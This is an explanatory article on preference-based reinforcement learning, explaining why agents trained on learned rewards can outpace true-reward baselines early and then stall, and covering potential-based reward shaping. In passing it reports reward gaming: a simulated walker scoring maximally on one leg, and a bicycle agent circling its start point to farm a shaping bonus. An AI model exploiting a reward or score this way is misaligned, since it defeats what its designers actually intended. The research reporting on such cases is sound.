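# Why agents trained on a learned reward can learn faster than agents trained on the true reward, and then stall

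## Training on a learned reward and scoring on the true one

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Usually a programmer writes the reward as a formula, such as a fixed number of points for each metre a simulated robot moves forward. For many tasks, nobody knows a good formula. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead compares short clips of the agent's behaviour. A neural network called the reward model learns from these comparisons to score behaviour, and the agent trains on those scores, which are the learned reward.

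Researchers mostly test such methods on simulated tasks that already have a reward formula. They hide the formula from the agent during training, then use it to score the result. The formula is the "true" reward only in the sense that it supplies the score, and it need not capture what anyone wants. For example, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found in *PEBBLE* that an agent trained on the standard formula for a walking robot could reach the maximum score while walking on one leg.

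Researchers usually compare the agent trained on the learned reward with a true-reward baseline, an agent trained directly on the true reward formula. On some simulated tasks, the baseline falls behind for part of the training, although one would expect it to lead throughout. The learned-reward agent's progress then flattens.

### How the agents learn

At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ (for a robot, its joint angles and speeds), picks an action $a_t$ (the forces at its joints) and receives a reward $r_t$. The policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now on:

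$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

Three further quantities measure how good a state or action is. The Q-function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. The value, $V^\pi(s)$, is the return it can expect if it follows its policy from $s$ onwards. The advantage is the difference, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. If a robot in mid-stride can expect a return of 50 from its usual behaviour and 53 from pushing harder with its back leg, the harder push has an advantage of 3. All three quantities depend on the policy as well as the reward, so the same push may be worthless to a robot that always falls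 over on the next step.

Policy gradient methods use the advantage directly. The agent runs its current policy for a while, estimates the advantage of each action it took, and shifts the policy's parameters $\theta$ along

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A^\pi(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big].$$

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) explains that a step along the policy gradient makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. The agent then collects new experience with the updated policy and repeats the process. An action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than average, is hard to estimate because a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, and other actions before and after also affect the rewards. The estimates therefore get noisier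 as the time horizon grows. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty of policy gradient methods, since the gradient is hard to estimate with low variance even though it is easy to write down.

Soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm behind most of the experiments on control tasks, goes about it differently. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, have the agent save every transition, meaning a state, an action, the reward and the next state, in a replay buffer. It learns from random batches drawn from this buffer, including experience that much older policies collected. One network, the critic, estimates the Q-function. Each update moves its estimate for a stored state and action towards

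$$r + \gamma\,\big(Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'|s')\big),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ an action the current policy would take there. Another network, the actor, is the policy, and each update moves it towards actions that the critic rates highly. The term with $\alpha$ is a bonus for acting randomly, which keeps the agent exploring. In practice SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overrate some actions and the actor then goes after the errors.

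SAC needs little data because it reuses old experience. Haarnoja and colleagues used it to teach a real four-legged robot to walk in about two hours, or 160,000 steps. Policy gradient methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which need new data for nearly every update, tend to be much slower on hard tasks.

SAC uses the reward only as the number $r$ in each stored transition, so a researcher can replace the true reward with a learned one and leave the rest of the algorithm alone. However, the stored rewards become outdated whenever the reward model changes, which causes problems for SAC. The scale of the reward also matters, because multiplying every reward by ten makes the bonus for randomness ten times smaller relative to the reward and changes how the agent behaves. Haarnoja and colleagues added an automatic adjustment of $\alpha$ largely for this reason.

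### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled preference-based training up to deep neural networks, and later methods mostly keep their loop:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program records what it does.
2. The program picks pairs of segments, short runs of consecutive states and actions, and an overseer judges which of each pair is better. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds.
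3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.
4. The agent trains on the rewards that the model assigns. Its behaviour changes, which produces new segments to compare, and the cycle starts again.

Step 3 needs a rule that links rewards to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^0$ depends on the learned reward $\hat r$ summed over each:

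$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1,a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1,a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^0,a_t^0)}$$

If the sums are 2 and 1, the model predicts a probability of $e^2/(e^2+e) \approx 0.73$ that the overseer prefers the segment with the higher sum. The Elo system in chess similarly predicts the odds of a win from the gap between two players' ratings.

Training then minimises the cross-entropy between predictions and answers,

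$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \big( y(0)\log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] + y(1)\log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] \big),$$

where the sum runs over all recorded comparisons and $y(1)$ is 1 if the overseer chose $\sigma^1$ and 0 if the overseer chose $\sigma^0$ (a tie puts one half on each). In the example, the loss is about 0.31 if the overseer did prefer the segment with the higher sum and about 1.31 if not. A wrong prediction costs more, and the next update moves the sums accordingly.

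This procedure leaves much about the reward undetermined. The formula uses only the difference between the sums, so sums of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, and comparisons between segments of equal length cannot fix the reward's overall level. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to zero mean and constant spread. If the overseer never errs, the scale is also undetermined, because scaling up a reward that already ranks every pair correctly lowers the loss further. Each comparison concerns the total over a segment, so the answers give little information about how that total is divided among the steps. A learned reward can therefore predict every answer correctly and still differ considerably from the true reward at individual steps.

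Hiring people to make thousands of comparisons is slow, so most experiments use a scripted overseer, a program that adds up the true reward over each clip and prefers the larger total. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for these methods, defines this perfectly consistent overseer and several flawed ones, including one that flips 10% of its answers and another that gives more weight to the end of each clip. The consistent overseer allows the cleanest comparison of the learned and true rewards, because its answers contain no human insight that the true reward lacks. Human comparisons can add such insight. In one of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, people judging a simulated four-legged robot were told to favour clips in which it stood upright, and that instruction itself proved to be useful guidance.

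### PEBBLE, the standard version with a replay buffer

Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods because these methods work better when the reward keeps changing. PEBBLE used SAC instead to get more out of each comparison, which required two additions.

The agent begins with unsupervised pre-training, which lasted 10,000 steps in the original experiments. An untrained robot mostly twitches, so an overseer would learn little about what it could do from watching two clips of it. Before the overseer compares any clips, the agent therefore trains on a substitute reward for novelty, the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the $k$-th nearest state in the replay buffer. This leads it to try many different movements.

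The other addition is relabelling. Each time the reward model changes, PEBBLE replaces every reward in the replay buffer with the new model's output. Otherwise the critic would learn from a mix of rewards from different versions of the model. On Quadruped-walk, where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk, Lee and colleagues found that relabelling alone improved performance significantly and that pre-training improved it further.

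In the locomotion experiments, each segment lasts 50 steps, and a session of comparisons takes place every 20,000 steps. The learned reward is the output of three small networks. Comparisons don't determine the reward's scale, so a tanh bounds the networks' outputs to stop it from growing without limit. On Walker-walk, the budget of 1,400 comparisons, at 140 per session, runs out after ten sessions, or roughly 200,000 steps. From then on, the agent trains on whatever the reward model has already learned.

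The scripted overseer in this example gives only 1,400 either-or answers in all, while the baseline receives the exact reward at every step. Even so, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons matched the performance of SAC trained on the true reward in all three locomotion tasks that Lee and colleagues tried.

PEBBLE is still the usual starting point. *PRIMT* (2025) uses PEBBLE's SAC settings for every method it tests, and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) builds on PEBBLE's SAC implementation and also includes PEBBLE as a baseline.

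### The baseline as an upper bound

The main comparison uses two agents, ideally identical except that one trains on the learned reward and the other on the true reward. Researchers periodically run both policies and add up the true reward each collects. Plotting these scores against training steps gives two learning curves that can be compared directly because they are in the same units.

It takes some effort to make sure that two agents differ only in their reward. Lee and colleagues describe the pre-training in *PEBBLE* as a feature of their own method. If the baseline starts without it, a lead for the preference-trained agent might come from its head start in exploring. In *B-Pref* they gave the same pre-training to every method, including SAC on the true reward. The environment can also reveal the task. In many simulated robot tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls, which gives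 the agent information about its goal even when the reward is hidden. Christiano and colleagues therefore removed such endings and put a penalty in the true reward instead.

Authors commonly call the true-reward baseline an upper bound. Lee and colleagues do so in *PEBBLE* because the true reward is also the measure of success. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still includes the environment's own reward "only as an upper bound for performance". Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call SAC on the true reward a reference upper bound, but report that their agent passed it early in training on some tasks. Christiano and colleagues (2017) were more careful. They aimed to do nearly as well as training on the true reward, but noted that human feedback might do better if it supplied a better-shaped reward,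 one that rewards useful behaviour sooner.

The reasoning behind the label is sound if the baseline finds an optimal policy. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected true return of a policy $\pi$, and let $\pi^*$ be a policy that maximizes it. Then $J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*)$ for every policy, whatever reward it was trained on, so no policy can have a higher expected true return than a baseline that finds $\pi^*$.

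But the inequality only sets an upper limit on both agents' scores. It doesn't determine which agent is closer to that limit at a given point in training. After 300,000 steps, both have half-trained policies, and no theorem ranks them. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that an idealised version of SAC reaches the best policy available to it, provided it evaluates each policy exactly and repeats evaluation and improvement without limit. That version can be run only when the states and actions fit in a table. The working algorithm uses neural networks and a small number of gradient steps instead, so the guarantee no longer applies. Even with a very long run, a real baseline may therefore settle below $\pi^*$.

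Two rewards that agree on the best policy can differ in how much they help an agent that is still far from it. For example, an agent might start at one end of a corridor where the true reward is 1 at the far end and 0 everywhere else. If it is trained on the true reward, it can't tell which actions are better until it reaches the far end by chance. A learned reward that rises a little with each step toward the far end has the same best policy, but an agent trained on it starts improving at once. The contrast is much less stark in the locomotion tasks, where the true reward arrives at every step.

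Over a long enough run, the baseline agent, which trains on the true reward, becomes more likely to score higher. If the learned reward ranks a suboptimal behaviour highest, an agent that optimises it perfectly still falls short of $J(\pi^*)$, a limit that the true reward doesn't impose. The agent trained on the learned reward can therefore lead early and then stall without contradicting the upper-bound argument.

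In these experiments the bound is slightly loose even for a perfect optimiser, because SAC maximises a discounted return plus a bonus for randomness, whereas the score is normally the undiscounted total reward over an episode. The training objective and the score differ more on Meta-world, a set of robot-arm tasks. There the baseline trains on a formula that gives a reward at each step, but the score is how often the arm succeeds, and a policy that maximises the formula need not succeed most often.

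A score reported only at convergence can also hide an early lead. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues divide the preference-trained agent's return by the baseline's, so that 1 means parity, and report the ratio at convergence. An agent that led for half the run and then stalled would score below 1, and its early lead would be visible only in the full learning curves.

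## Experiments in which the learned reward won, and when it stopped winning

Christiano and colleagues found a small advantage for the learned reward as early as 2017. They trained agents on eight tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, from balancing a pendulum to making a four-legged robot called Ant run. The baseline agents trained on the true reward. Others trained on reward models fitted to 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from a scripted overseer, or to 700 human answers. The agents with 700 scripted answers nearly matched the baseline on all eight tasks, and those with 1,400 did slightly better than the baseline.

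Christiano and colleagues called this result surprising. Human insight can't explain it, because the answers came from a script. The evidence is weak, because the lead was slight, each curve averages only five runs, and training on learned rewards was less stable.

All the agents used TRPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Such an agent may explore too little when its reward keeps changing, so Christiano and colleagues added a bonus for random behaviour when they trained on a learned reward. They mention no bonus for the baseline, so extra exploration may also explain part of the lead.

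They also replaced early episode endings with penalties, which could matter too. They kept the TRPO settings that work well on standard tasks, so the baseline may not have performed as well as it could on the modified ones.

Human answers were usually somewhat less efficient than scripted ones, ranging from half as efficient to equally efficient depending on the task. On the Ant task, however, human answers did much better than scripted ones, though the human curve comes from a single run. The written instructions told people to prefer the clip in which the robot stood upright, or failing that, the one in which its centre was higher, and to use speed only to break ties. The true reward also contained a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

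The other exception was Enduro, an Atari racing game where the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, so the baseline, an algorithm called A3C, seldom received a reward to learn from. The scripted overseer didn't help much, because it scored clips by the same rarely earned points. People tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their answers beat A3C but did only about as well as DQN, another algorithm that trains on the true reward.

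In both Ant and Enduro, people added guidance that the true reward lacked or expressed badly. These results show that human feedback can be better than a reward formula, but they don't explain why a reward model trained on labels computed from the true reward would ever beat that reward. The later experiments with scripted overseers raise this harder question.

The 2017 experiments also couldn't show what happens when feedback ends, because feedback continued throughout training. Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the MuJoCo comparisons before training, then gradually reduced the rate of new comparisons to half its initial level after two million time steps. Agents that instead received every comparison at the start did poorly.

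### A lead that ended in a stall

Hu and colleagues report the clearest case in which agents trained on a learned reward led at first and then stalled. Their method, QPA (query-policy alignment), builds on PEBBLE and has the overseer compare only the agent's recent behaviour. They tested it on six locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems, and on three robot-arm tasks from Meta-world. A scripted overseer answered every comparison without error, and they ran each method five times on each task.

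The overseer stopped providing comparisons partway through training. The table gives the number of comparisons on each task, the approximate step at which they ran out, and the average scores at the end of training. The step follows from the size of each feedback session and the interval between sessions. Locomotion scores can reach 1,000, and the robot-arm scores are success rates.

| Task | Comparisons | Feedback ends near step | SAC on true reward | QPA | PEBBLE |
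|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 100 | 200,000 | 949 | 803 | 389 |
| Walker-run | 100 | 200,000 | 832 | 468 | 234 |
| Cheetah-run | 100 | 200,000 | 812 | 653 | 521 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 300,000 | 925 | 670 | 491 |
| Quadruped-run | 1,000 | 300,000 | 660 | 496 | 410 |
| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 503 | 467 | 385 |
| Door-unlock | 2,000 | 400,000 | 100% | 80% | 74% |
| Drawer-open | 3,000 | 500,000 | 92% | 65% | 58% |
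| Door-open | 3,000 | 500,000 | 100% | 84% | 80% |

On Quadruped-walk and Quadruped-run, QPA was ahead of the baseline, SAC trained on the true reward, early in training. QPA's progress stagnated once the comparisons stopped, and SAC overtook it. By the end of training, SAC led on all nine tasks.

Five runs are few for results this variable. QPA's final scores on Quadruped-walk average 670, with a standard deviation of 302. If most of that spread is between runs, the baseline's final lead of about 255 points is a little under two standard errors, as is its lead on Quadruped-run. Even the baseline's eventual win on these two tasks is therefore less certain than it appears from the averages. Its win on Walker-run is much more certain, at about five standard errors.

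Unlike Enduro, the quadruped tasks have dense rewards. Lee and colleagues chose such tasks for their benchmark, including Quadruped-walk, partly to avoid the exploration problems that sparse rewards cause. The baseline received a reward for its posture and speed at every step, so a complete lack of signal doesn't explain why it fell behind. Task difficulty alone doesn't predict where the learned reward gets ahead either. Humanoid-stand has more joints to control and lower scores for every method, yet Hu and colleagues don't name it among the tasks where QPA got ahead.

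To investigate the early lead, they reran QPA with more comparisons in total and with feedback throughout training. QPA then often learned faster than SAC trained on the true reward, and on Quadruped-run it also reached higher scores. This suggests that the stall is not inevitable and is related to the supply of feedback.

More comparisons also raised the final score in most of the other tests. On Quadruped-run, QPA finished at 404 with 600 comparisons and 496 with 1,000. On Humanoid-stand, it finished at 79 with 5,000 comparisons and 467 with 10,000. Cheetah-run was an exception, with almost the same score for 100 comparisons as for 140. QPA might therefore have gained from the extra comparisons in the continued-feedback experiment even if they had all arrived early, so we can't tell from that experiment whether receiving feedback late in training helped in itself.

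### What else differed between QPA and its baseline

QPA also changes how it samples training data when feedback stops. While comparisons are still coming in, it draws half of each training batch from the agent's most recent trajectories (ten on most tasks) and half from the whole replay buffer, a method Hu and colleagues call hybrid experience replay. After the last comparison, it switches to ordinary replay, which samples only from the whole buffer.

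The reward model therefore stops improving at the same time as the agent starts to learn from older experience, and either change could slow the agent down. Hu and colleagues found that QPA did worse on locomotion tasks when they left out hybrid replay from the start, so switching away from it may well matter. Under their switching rule, an agent that receives feedback throughout training also keeps hybrid replay throughout. The continued-feedback experiment therefore changes how long hybrid replay lasts as well as the number and timing of the comparisons.

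Hybrid replay may also explain part of QPA's early lead. It acts directly on the policy's training and doesn't need a learned reward, so the baseline, SAC on the true reward, could have used it too but didn't. When Hu and colleagues added hybrid replay alone to PEBBLE, results improved slightly on some tasks. The curves don't show how much of QPA's lead would remain if the baseline also used hybrid replay.

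Two other differences are less worrying. QPA starts with 9,000 steps of unsupervised pre-training, which may give it a head start over a baseline without any. But PEBBLE has the same pre-training and did substantially worse than QPA on all six locomotion tasks, including the two where QPA got ahead of the baseline, so pre-training alone can't explain the lead. QPA also uses data augmentation, cutting each compared pair of segments into 20 pairs of shorter snippets with the same label. This only affects how well the reward model learns, and the baseline has no reward model to train. If augmentation makes the learned reward more useful, the resulting lead still comes from the learned reward.

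QPA's early lead shows that a learned reward combined with a different replay scheme can beat SAC for a while. To attribute the lead to the reward itself, one would want to train two otherwise identical agents, one on the learned reward and the other on the true reward.

### New agents on a frozen reward

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*. Their method, REED, also trains the reward model to predict the state that follows each action. The model can learn this from everything the agent does, including behaviour that no overseer has compared. In most of their experiments, the agent and its reward model learn together, as in PEBBLE. In a further experiment, they froze the finished reward model and used it to train a new SAC agent from scratch.

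On Quadruped-walk, the new agents learned faster on the frozen REED reward than on the true reward whenever the reward model had learned from more than 200 comparisons, which surprised Metcalf and colleagues. This result is better evidence than QPA's lead because both agents run ordinary SAC on a fixed reward, so differences in replay or a head start from pre-training can't explain it.

The two rewards may still differ in scale, and SAC is sensitive to reward scale. A tanh function keeps REED's learned reward between −1 and 1, but that doesn't give it the same average or spread as the true reward. A stricter comparison would also match their scales.

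In this experiment, agents learned faster on a frozen reward, which received no new comparisons, than on the true reward. Continuing feedback therefore isn't necessary for a lead, at least once a reward model has learned from enough behaviour. On the same task, with more than 200 comparisons, the new agents also outperformed the original agents that had trained alongside the reward model. This bears on the stall because the finished reward model was evidently good enough to support better behaviour than the original agents reached, so at least part of their shortfall had some other cause.

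The same pattern didn't hold on Walker-walk, where new agents usually did slightly worse than the original ones. Metcalf and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward models had overfitted to the behaviour they learned from. On Quadruped-walk, new agents trained on reward models without REED's second task did worse than the original agents, matched them or did better, depending on the number of comparisons.

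### Leads in the jointly trained agents

In its main results, REED also outscored the baseline on average on Quadruped-walk, over ten runs in which the reward model and agent learned together. Metcalf and colleagues divide the learned-reward agent's score by the baseline's at each point in training and average the ratios, so 1 means parity. With an error-free overseer, REED averaged 1.1 with 500 comparisons, 1.1 with 1,000 and 1.3 with 2,000. RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net, two other extensions of PEBBLE, also averaged 1.1 with 500 comparisons. Plain PEBBLE stayed below parity even with 2,000, at 0.94.

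An average of ratios could easily hide a stall, because it gives a lot of weight to the start of training, when the baseline's scores are low. Suppose an agent scores 150 against the baseline's 50 early on and 600 against 900 at the end. The ratios are 3 and 0.67, which average 1.83, although the agent finishes a third below the baseline. An average above 1 therefore points to a lead at some stage, but not necessarily at the end.

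The lead also depended on accurate answers. When the overseer answered 10% of the comparisons wrongly, REED's average on Quadruped-walk with 2,000 comparisons fell from 1.3 to 0.47 in one version of the method and to 0.70 in the other. An overseer that erred mostly when two segments were close in quality did much less harm and left both versions near parity. So the amount of feedback isn't enough to predict a lead.

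REED's results add some support to QPA's, since a different group, using a different way of choosing comparisons, also found that agents trained on the learned reward led on one of the same tasks. But the two studies aren't fully independent. Both built on the code from *B-Pref*, and both trained SAC on the quadruped tasks with a learning rate of 0.0001, a fifth of the rate they used for the walker tasks. If that rate is too low for the true reward, it would slow both baselines. The learned-reward agents used the same rate, but it may have slowed them less, because the best rate can depend on the reward.

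On the other locomotion tasks, agents trained with REED didn't outperform agents trained on the true reward on average. With an error-free overseer, REED's best averages were 0.90 on Walker-walk and 0.94 on Cheetah-run. So the evidence from SAC agents with scripted overseers comes mainly from one simulated robot, the quadruped.

### Comparisons without a reward model

Two more recent studies report that preference-trained agents match or beat their baselines, but neither cleanly compares a learned reward with the true one.

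*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) uses no reward model. Its algorithm, DFA (dual-feedback actor), trains a critic on the true reward, as SAC does. For each state in a training batch, DFA compares the action the agent took there with the action it took in the most similar other state in the replay buffer. It labels the action with the higher Q-value as preferred and trains the policy to choose preferred actions more often. DFA creates 256 such comparisons at every update, so it never runs out of feedback.

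Over ten million steps and five runs, DFA matched or exceeded SAC on four MuJoCo tasks (Walker2d, Hopper, Swimmer and Humanoid), with smoother learning curves. On a fifth task, in which a car must build momentum to climb a hill, Khorasani and colleagues found no settings that let SAC learn at all, while DFA learned a good policy.

DFA still needs the true reward at every step to train its critic, so its success shows that turning value estimates into comparisons can be a good way to train a policy, but not whether a reward fitted to comparisons is easier to learn from. Khorasani and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, DFA's loss and SAC's objective have the same best policy. Under those conditions, any advantage for DFA would have to come from how the policy changes during training.

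The baseline may also have been weak. Both algorithms used small networks, with 64 units per layer compared with 1,024 in QPA's experiments, and a replay buffer of only 20,000 transitions. With 32 simulations running in parallel, the buffer held about 625 steps from each, so SAC had little old experience to reuse. Khorasani and colleagues also tuned the weight of the randomness bonus separately for each algorithm, and the two weights differed on Walker2d and Hopper.

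*MAPL* (2026) compares robot locomotion policies at the end of training. On every terrain, policies trained on its reward models, each fitted to 500 pairs of trajectories, matched a baseline trained on well-tuned expert rewards, and on some terrains they beat it. The baseline was again supposed to be an upper bound. The policies were scored on how closely the robot followed a commanded velocity. If the expert reward also includes terms for other goals, such as smooth movement, the baseline gave up some accuracy to satisfy them, and beating it on this score wouldn't mean that the learned reward was easier to learn from.

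### The more common result

More often, the agent trained on the learned reward scores lower than the one trained on the true reward. This happened in several of the seven Atari games that Christiano and colleagues tried. With a scripted overseer, their agents matched or came close to the true-reward agents on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert, they learned more slowly but got near the same level, and on Space Invaders and Breakout, they never caught up.

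The gap tends to be widest when comparisons are scarce. With only 50 comparisons, REED recovered 83% of the baseline's performance on Quadruped-walk and 66% on Walker-walk, compared with 38% and 21% for PEBBLE. This is a large gain in efficiency, as Metcalf and colleagues say, but REED still fell well short of the true reward. These percentages are averages over training, so an agent that learned slowly but finished strongly would look worse here than in a table of final scores.

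More feedback doesn't always close the gap. On a Meta-world task in which a robot arm has to press a button, REED averaged 65% of the baseline's performance with both 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons. In a small grid world, Khorasani and colleagues fitted reward models to simulated human comparisons, and agents trained on these models fell short of an agent trained on the true reward, even when the experience used to fit the models was doubled.

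*Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, by Merk, Geles and colleagues, reports a similar shortfall on a harder control problem. They trained a simulated drone to fly repeated vertical loops, called powerloops. The baseline was PPO with a hand-written reward. An existing preference-based version of PPO reached 55.2% of the baseline's performance with 1,000 scripted comparisons. Their own version, which accounts for the reward model's uncertainty, reached 88.4%.

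On Walker-walk, PPO on the true reward scored 931, compared with 719 for the existing preference-based method and 815 for the paper's own method. Each figure is the best average score during training, over three runs. The agents trained on a learned reward scored lower even though this measure ignores any decline after the peak.

Merk and colleagues also compared the hand-written drone reward with human judgement. The two agreed on which of two flights was better only 60.7% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. A later version of the study, *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), calls for work with several annotators to find out how consistent such preferences are, so the exact figure may not hold for other people. The low agreement still raises doubts about what the 88.4% measures, because the hand-written reward was used both to train the baseline and to compute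 the score.

Hu and colleagues found the same problem on Cheetah-run, where the true reward depends only on forward speed. Their scripted overseer preferred a robot moving forward while lying down to one standing still, whereas a person would normally prefer the opposite. When trained on 100 human comparisons instead, the robot ran more naturally and was less likely to roll over. An agent trained on human preferences may therefore score lower on the true reward for behaviour that people consider an improvement.

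## Learned rewards that carry information about later steps

Hu and colleagues suggest that QPA got ahead early because its learned reward could "encode the long-term horizon information". The learned score for an action may already reflect what the action leads to, whereas an agent trained on the true reward has to discover those consequences by trial and error.

A reward that carries information about later steps can speed up learning, and in some cases it provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Whether a reward model learns to include this information depends on how the overseer judges segments.

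### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Programmers often add hints to a reward so that useful behaviour is rewarded sooner. This is called reward shaping, and it can easily distort the task. In the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

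Klassen shows the same problem in a short row of states. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If it also earns a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal, a step forward scores 2 and a step back scores −1, so each round trip gains 1 point. The task has no discounting, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough outscores one that reaches the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

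$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

and the agent trains on $r + F$. In Klassen's row of states, a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal gives a bonus of 3 for a step forward and −3 for a step back. A round trip then costs 2 points, exactly as it did without the bonus.

The same cancellation happens along any path. Over two steps the discounted bonuses are $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$ and $\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big)$, and the two terms in $\Phi(s_1)$ cancel. Over $T$ steps only the ends remain:

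$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the episode ends in a state with potential 0, or runs so long that $\gamma^T$ is close to 0, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't change where it started, so the bonus lowers the return of every policy by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may alter the best policy unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

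Klassen points out that, for any policy, shaping turns the Q-function into $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ and the value into $V(s) - \Phi(s)$. Their difference, the advantage, doesn't change. A policy gradient method with exact advantages would therefore make the same updates with or without shaping. Potential-based shaping can help policy gradient methods only because they have to estimate advantages from limited experience.

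### A corridor in which every mistake costs something at once

In the corridor example, the true reward is again 1 for entering the goal and 0 for every other step, but now $\gamma = 0.9$. Under the best policy, the agent walks straight to the goal. The value of this policy is 1 from the square next to the goal, 0.9 from two steps away, 0.81 from three and 0.729 from four. The potential here is this optimal value, $V^*(s)$, and is 0 at the goal.

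From three steps away, a step forward scores $0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.81 = 0$, and a step back scores $0.9 \times 0.729 - 0.81 \approx -0.154$. The true reward is 0 in both cases.

| Steps from the goal | Optimal value | Shaped reward for a step forward | Shaped reward for a step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.190 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.154 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0 | −0.139 |

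With the shaped reward, the agent can tell the two directions apart after a single step, without first having to reach the goal.

The shaped reward in this example is $r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$. The first two terms, averaged over the possible next states, equal $Q^*(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. The shaped reward is therefore $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, the optimal advantage $A^*(s,a)$. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. An agent with this reward doesn't need to look ahead, because the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal.

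A designer who knew $V^*$ would not need to train an agent, but rough estimates of it can also speed up learning. In one of Ng and colleagues' tests, each move across a grid succeeded 80% of the time, so they estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal, divided by 0.8. They report that potentials based on distance or on subgoals can shorten learning substantially.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) shows that in Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of Q-values, potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting with better estimates, which explains its benefit. The paper compares two learners with the same experience. One receives the bonuses $F$, while the other receives none but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every Q-value in its table. Wiewiora proves that both make identical updates and, under the usual rules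 for choosing actions, behave identically.

This equivalence suggests why a lead from shaping might be temporary. As the baseline's estimates improve, a good starting point matters less and the baseline catches up. If the agent trained on a learned reward finishes with a lower score than the baseline, there must be another cause, such as errors in the learned reward, because exact shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

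Starting estimates can also slow learning. Wiewiora warns that if Q-values start below their optimal level, the time to find a goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, estimates that start too high avoid this. In the corridor, a table of zeros is too low for the true reward because the optimal values are positive. For the shaped reward, zero is correct for a step forward and too high for a step back, so the agent quickly learns to avoid stepping back.

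Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, derive how much a rough guess of the optimal value can reduce the experience an agent needs. Their algorithm starts with a guess that is never below the optimal value when multiplied by some factor $\beta$. It explores by favouring actions it has rarely tried, and uses the guess to limit both this exploration and its own value estimates. Once these limits rule out an action as the best, the agent stops taking it and no longer explores states that only such actions can reach.

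If the agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, shaping can rule out half of the states. The main term in Gupta and colleagues' bound on the agent's total shortfall grows with the square root of the number of states left, so halving that number reduces the term by about 29%. In their simulations, shaping helped much more in this corridor than in one where the agent started at the far end and had no states behind it to explore.

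These proofs and simulations cover small mazes, and the algorithm uses the guess to steer exploration instead of adding $F$ to the reward. They show that information about later steps can reduce how much experience an agent needs, but they don't estimate the reduction for a simulated robot that gets a reward at every step.

### What a reward model learns from judgements of regret

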